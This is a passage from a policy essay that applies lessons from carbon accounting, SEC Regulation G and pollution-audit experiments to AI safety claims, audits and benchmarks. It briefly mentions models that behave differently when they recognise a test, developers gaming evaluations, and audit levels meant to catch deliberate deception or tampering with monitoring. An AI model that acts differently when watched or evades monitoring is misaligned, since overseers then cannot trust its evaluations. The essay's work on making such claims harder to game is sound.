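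It is also not known who would sign. Altman linked the idea to the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to establish safety standards. Kaplan said he was eager to work on shared measures, but that is well short of accepting a limit. On the day Altman and Brockman published their statement, Amodei announced a different kind of restriction. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. A waiting period doesn't require a capability score, but someone still has to define "frontier model" and decide when the 14 days begin.

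*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on OpenAI's statement, calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is unfair to Pachocki, who gave other companies real data to argue over, but no company has to stop at a particular figure until they agree on one.

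## Which safeguards make a convention harder to game?

Carbon accountants have argued about these problems for 25 years, and some of their remedies would also help with AI safety claims. But carbon and AI risk differ in ways that limit what carries over:

- Everyone agrees on what a tonne of carbon dioxide is, so companies mostly argue about whose tonne it is. AI risk has no agreed unit.
- Electricity doesn't react to a meter. Developers can train a model for a test, and some models behave differently when they recognise one.
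- An electricity meter from 2015 still works, while an AI test can become too easy within months. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.
- A company that emits too much one year can make up for it the next. No number of good years makes up for a catastrophe, and good years reveal little about the danger. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, 20 years will still pass without one 82% of the time (0.99^20). If it is 0.1% a year, the figure is 98%.

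Rules about people, such as who pays and who votes, should carry over easily to AI safety, but remedies that check a company's figure against a physical quantity need a substitute for that quantity.

### Two figures and the steps between them

American companies must calculate their profits by a common set of rules, GAAP. From the mid-1990s, a growing number also publicised their own earnings figures, which were usually higher because they left out costs the companies considered exceptional. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation G in 2003. A company may still publish its own figure, but it must also give the closest GAAP figure and a reconciliation showing each step between the two. For example, if a company reports earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, the reconciliation must start from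 net income, according to the law firm Cooley (2025). Related rules forbid companies from giving their own figure more emphasis than the GAAP one.

Parsons (2026), in *Lessons for Scope 2 Greenhouse Gas Emissions Accounting*, recommends the same approach for carbon. Companies could publish estimates of the emissions they had avoided elsewhere, but they could not subtract them from their own Scope 2 figure. He reviews the research on Regulation G and finds that companies' adjustments became more informative and that managers became less likely to use them to hit earnings targets, though some still mislead investors. (The Nuclear Energy Institute funded his work. Its members would probably gain from hourly matching, though not obviously from reconciliation.)

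Companies have published two Scope 2 figures since 2015, but without the steps between them. For the company with 40,000 tonnes by location and zero by contract, a reconciliation might look like this:

| | Tonnes |
| --- | --- |
| Location-based figure | 40,000 |
| Certificates from plants that were already running | −28,000 |
| Long contracts signed before the plants existed | −12,000 |
| Market-based figure | 0 |

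Readers needed a table like this to tell how much of Meta's 273-tonne figure came from contracts that might have led to new plants. Producing one would take little work, because a company already has the numbers.

GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* goes further by reviving the critics' proposal to keep certificates out of the inventory altogether. Analysts would estimate how much the whole certificate market had cut emissions in a year, and each company would report its share in a separate statement. If the market had cut emissions by 1 million tonnes, a company that emitted 40,000 tonnes and held 2% of the certificates would report 40,000 tonnes in its inventory and 20,000 tonnes avoided in the separate statement. The estimate is the weak point because researchers still dispute what would have happened without the market.

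Reconciliation also has weaknesses. In a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 77% of investor-relations officers said later SEC guidance had complicated the earnings process and made press releases too long. These officers have an interest in a simple story, but a long table doesn't help if nobody reads it. Regulators can also loosen the rules. Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC’s Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics* explains that SEC staff later based the ban on removing "nonrecurring" costs on the label rather than the nature of the cost, so a company could leave out a cost that came up every year if it didn't call the cost nonrecurring.

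The larger difficulty is that AI has no equivalent of a GAAP figure to start from. The nearest substitute is a result under standard test conditions, like the one ARC Prize publishes beside each developer's preferred score. An independent party needs to write such conditions for dangerous capabilities too.

### Who pays and who votes

A compulsory fee, like the one New York will charge AI developers, would end the GHG Protocol's dependence on donations. If 1,000 large companies each paid $10,000, it would collect $10 million a year, slightly more than its entire grant from the Bezos Earth Fund. But a private body can't force anyone to pay, and a fee gives companies another reason to stop using its standard. A fee is therefore most practical where the law already requires companies to use the standard.

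Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between the rule-maker and the companies. Without them, an expert could soften a rule in March and join a company that benefits from it in April. Brundage and colleagues want such periods for AI auditors, in both directions. Finance already uses them, which shows that they are workable but not how much bias they prevent. They would do more harm in AI because the field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety evaluation organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff, and a long ban would exclude many of the people who know how the companies' systems work. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting people who recently worked for a company do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor who owns no shares in it.

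Limiting each group's seats can prevent any one group from blocking a rule alone. On the GHG Protocol's board, where any four members can block a rule, a limit of three seats per group would be enough. But dissenters with seats can still lose. According to the GHG Management Institute, whose director was one of the critics, the Protocol adopted the market-based method in 2015 despite objections from members of its technical working group.

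The members also have to talk to each other. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2023), at Columbia University, warned of "echo chambers" in which like-minded groups send the Protocol their views but never discuss them with opponents. It held five workshops to bring the two sides together. Balanced membership also costs money, because unions and environmental groups need paid staff to participate.

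Published minutes would help outsiders see which arguments won, and the European Ombudsman has encouraged more openness for similar reasons. The best argument against publishing votes is that secrecy protects members who vote against their employers' interests. The Protocol could get most of the benefit by publishing how many business members and how many researchers voted each way, without names.

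### Auditors with access

An outside auditor can check evidence that a company has good reason to keep secret. How much this proves depends on what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Length | What an audit could detect | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
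| 2 | Months | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. At level 2, they rerun some of its tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all advanced developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, and they call the costs very uncertain. But money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies with hundreds of millions of dollars a year in revenue.

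A company could also game an audit by choosing what the auditor examines. It might offer its best-behaved public model while running a riskier one internally, and the auditor's favourable report would be accurate but misleading. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors can.

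Outside audits are about to become more common, since developers have until 31 December to hire auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. California has created a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

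An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for the current audit doesn't depend on the result. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher.

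The experiment covered 473 plants, of which 233 got a different system, as 3ie, an organisation that promotes evaluations of development programmes, describes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the audits.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

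The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Since the plants got these changes as a package, the experiment can't show which mattered most. AI auditors also have no equivalent of a pollution reading to recheck, although a second team could repeat some of their tests. If an auditor had misreported 5 tests out of 50, a team that reran 10 at random would have a 69% chance of rerunning at least one of those five.

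Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor, including payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator, or an industry levy. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an auditor misses a danger. But an insurer that excludes catastrophes from its policies would have little reason to look for catastrophic risks.

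### Tests set in advance and tests kept secret

A company that tries several methods can publish the result it likes best. Dave and colleagues cite research showing that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before it released Llama 4, and that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

A convention is harder to game if a company has to name its test method, number of attempts and threshold before testing. In a test for dangerous abilities, a company would prefer the lowest score. Suppose it could defend five methods, and each has a 20% chance of putting a dangerous model below the threshold. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one method does so is 1 − 0.8^5 = 67%. If the company has to commit to one method in advance, the chance falls to 20%.

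Setting a test in advance takes almost no effort, but it can lock in a bad test. A company should therefore be able to correct mistakes, as long as it publishes both the original plan and the change. A more serious problem is that developers can train for a test they know. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping the questions secret, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in environments where the company can't watch the tests. But outsiders can't judge whether secret questions are any good.

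Dave and colleagues examined secret tests in a simulated market where six AI companies competed over 40 months on 13 benchmarks, watched by investors, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of customers. In one set of runs, language models made the strategic decisions for the companies, investors and regulator. The researchers measured the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well it served the customers whose needs were closest to that benchmark.

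When the evaluator switched from public tests to private ones, the gap shrank on ten benchmarks and widened on three: following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened because the private versions rewarded a slightly different mix of skills. Suppose a model scores 50 for medical knowledge and 80 for general reasoning:

- A public test that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning gives it 0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 80 = 60.5.
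- A private test that weights them equally gives it 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 65.

The score goes up, though the model is no more useful to a doctor.

The researchers chose the weights themselves and represented secrecy mainly by changing them. When the private tests kept the public tests' weights, the consistent pattern disappeared. The simulation also leaves out companies' internal tests for dangerous abilities. Dave and colleagues treat its results as hypotheses, but one is easy to act on. An evaluator who writes a secret version of a test should check that it measures the same skills as the public one.

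They also ran a small test of what happens when companies pay the evaluator, get early access to new benchmarks and can submit up to ten versions of a model. The average gap between scores and satisfaction widened by about 0.01 in both runs. Two runs are very little evidence, and the test can't separate the effect of the fees from that of the extra submissions.

### Set dates for review

Companies still use Scope 2 emissions rules from 2015, and an AI test of that age would be useless. Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, its models after each major training run, release or incident, and the models' everyday behaviour through continuous monitoring. A safety certificate would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed materially.

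"Material change" has no agreed definition, so companies would have a reason to call their changes minor. Every review also gives lobbyists another opportunity, as the loosening of the SEC's rules suggests. If the old certificate stays valid when a review runs late, the company benefits from the delay. Letting the certificate expire would give the company a reason to help finish the review, but the reviewer would need enough staff to avoid punishing companies for its own delays.

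### One claim, rewritten

Suppose an invented developer publishes this sentence about a new model:

> "The model completed only 14% of our cyberattack tasks, well below our threshold of 50%."

The model did complete 7 of the 50 tasks the developer ran, but it had one attempt at each task, lacked the tools that customers get, and refused many of the requests.

Now suppose the developer had to set the test conditions in advance and reconcile any other figure it wanted to publish. It would have to write something like this:

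> "The model completed 31 of 50 cyberattack tasks (62%), above our threshold of 50%. We published the test conditions on 3 March, before testing began: refusals off, customer tools on, and ten attempts per task. With refusals on, no tools, and one attempt per task, it completed 7 (14%)."

The reconciliation would follow:

| | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt, no tools, refusals on | 7 |
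| Turning refusals off | +9 |
| Adding customer tools | +6 |
| Allowing ten attempts | +9 |
| Result under the published conditions | 31 |

The developer can still publish its 14%, but it can no longer use that figure to avoid its own safeguards.

A developer could still game this rule. The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, because tools don't help a model that refuses to start. The rule should therefore specify the order. The developer also chose the 50 tasks and the threshold, and an outside auditor would have to judge whether they were reasonable.

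### Where a weak rule can backfire

A minimum standard can even reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer invests in safety, the specialist adds to it, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety.

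In the simplest version, each firm receives half the safety level as revenue and pays the square of its own investment. Solving their equations for different minimum standards gives:

| Minimum standard | Developer invests | Specialist invests | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
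| 0.38, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If only the specialist has to meet a safety standard, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the law forces the specialist to make up the difference. When both firms have to meet standards, each can rely on the other to do so, which raises safety and both firms' profits.

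The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that every firm obeys, and that a regulator can measure safety on a single scale. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because AI risk has no agreed unit. Still, firms plausibly have an incentive to leave safety work to others, which is a reason for rules to cover both the developer and the companies that build on its AI model.

### Will strict rules drive companies away?

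Strict rules achieve nothing in a voluntary scheme if every company leaves. 3Degrees, a firm that helps companies buy clean energy, argues in its *Open letter to the GHGP Secretariat* that detailed Scope 2 reporting would burden companies that use moderate amounts of electricity and have few staff to manage it. It also reports that about 500 companies, 10% of those that report, produce 80% of all reported Scope 2 emissions. A strict rule for those 500 and a simple one for the rest would cover most of the emissions without burdening most companies.

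Companies' response to Regulation G offers some reassurance, because it shows that they will keep publishing an optional figure under stricter conditions. Fewer companies published their own earnings figures in 2002 and 2003, but the practice soon recovered, and Parsons reports that 88% of the S&P 500 eventually used it. However, those companies couldn't leave GAAP itself, so their response doesn't show that companies will stay in a scheme they are free to leave.

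A stricter rule can also be worth losing members over. Suppose 100 companies of equal size belong to a carbon scheme. Each cuts its real emissions by 2% under a loose rule, and each remaining member cuts them by 10% under a strict one. The strict rule achieves more if more than 20 companies stay. Even fewer need to stay if the loose rule mostly encourages companies to buy spare certificates instead of cutting emissions. The public would lose data on the companies that left, though, and some of them might have improved if they had stayed.

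This arithmetic doesn't work for AI, because one careless developer could cause a catastrophe that all the others had avoided. Some developers have accepted demanding rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports one example, and most leading developers signed the EU's Code of Practice. But Meta refused to sign, and a voluntary scheme can't bind a company that refuses to join. The risk that companies will leave is therefore a better reason to put the minimum rules into law than to weaken them.
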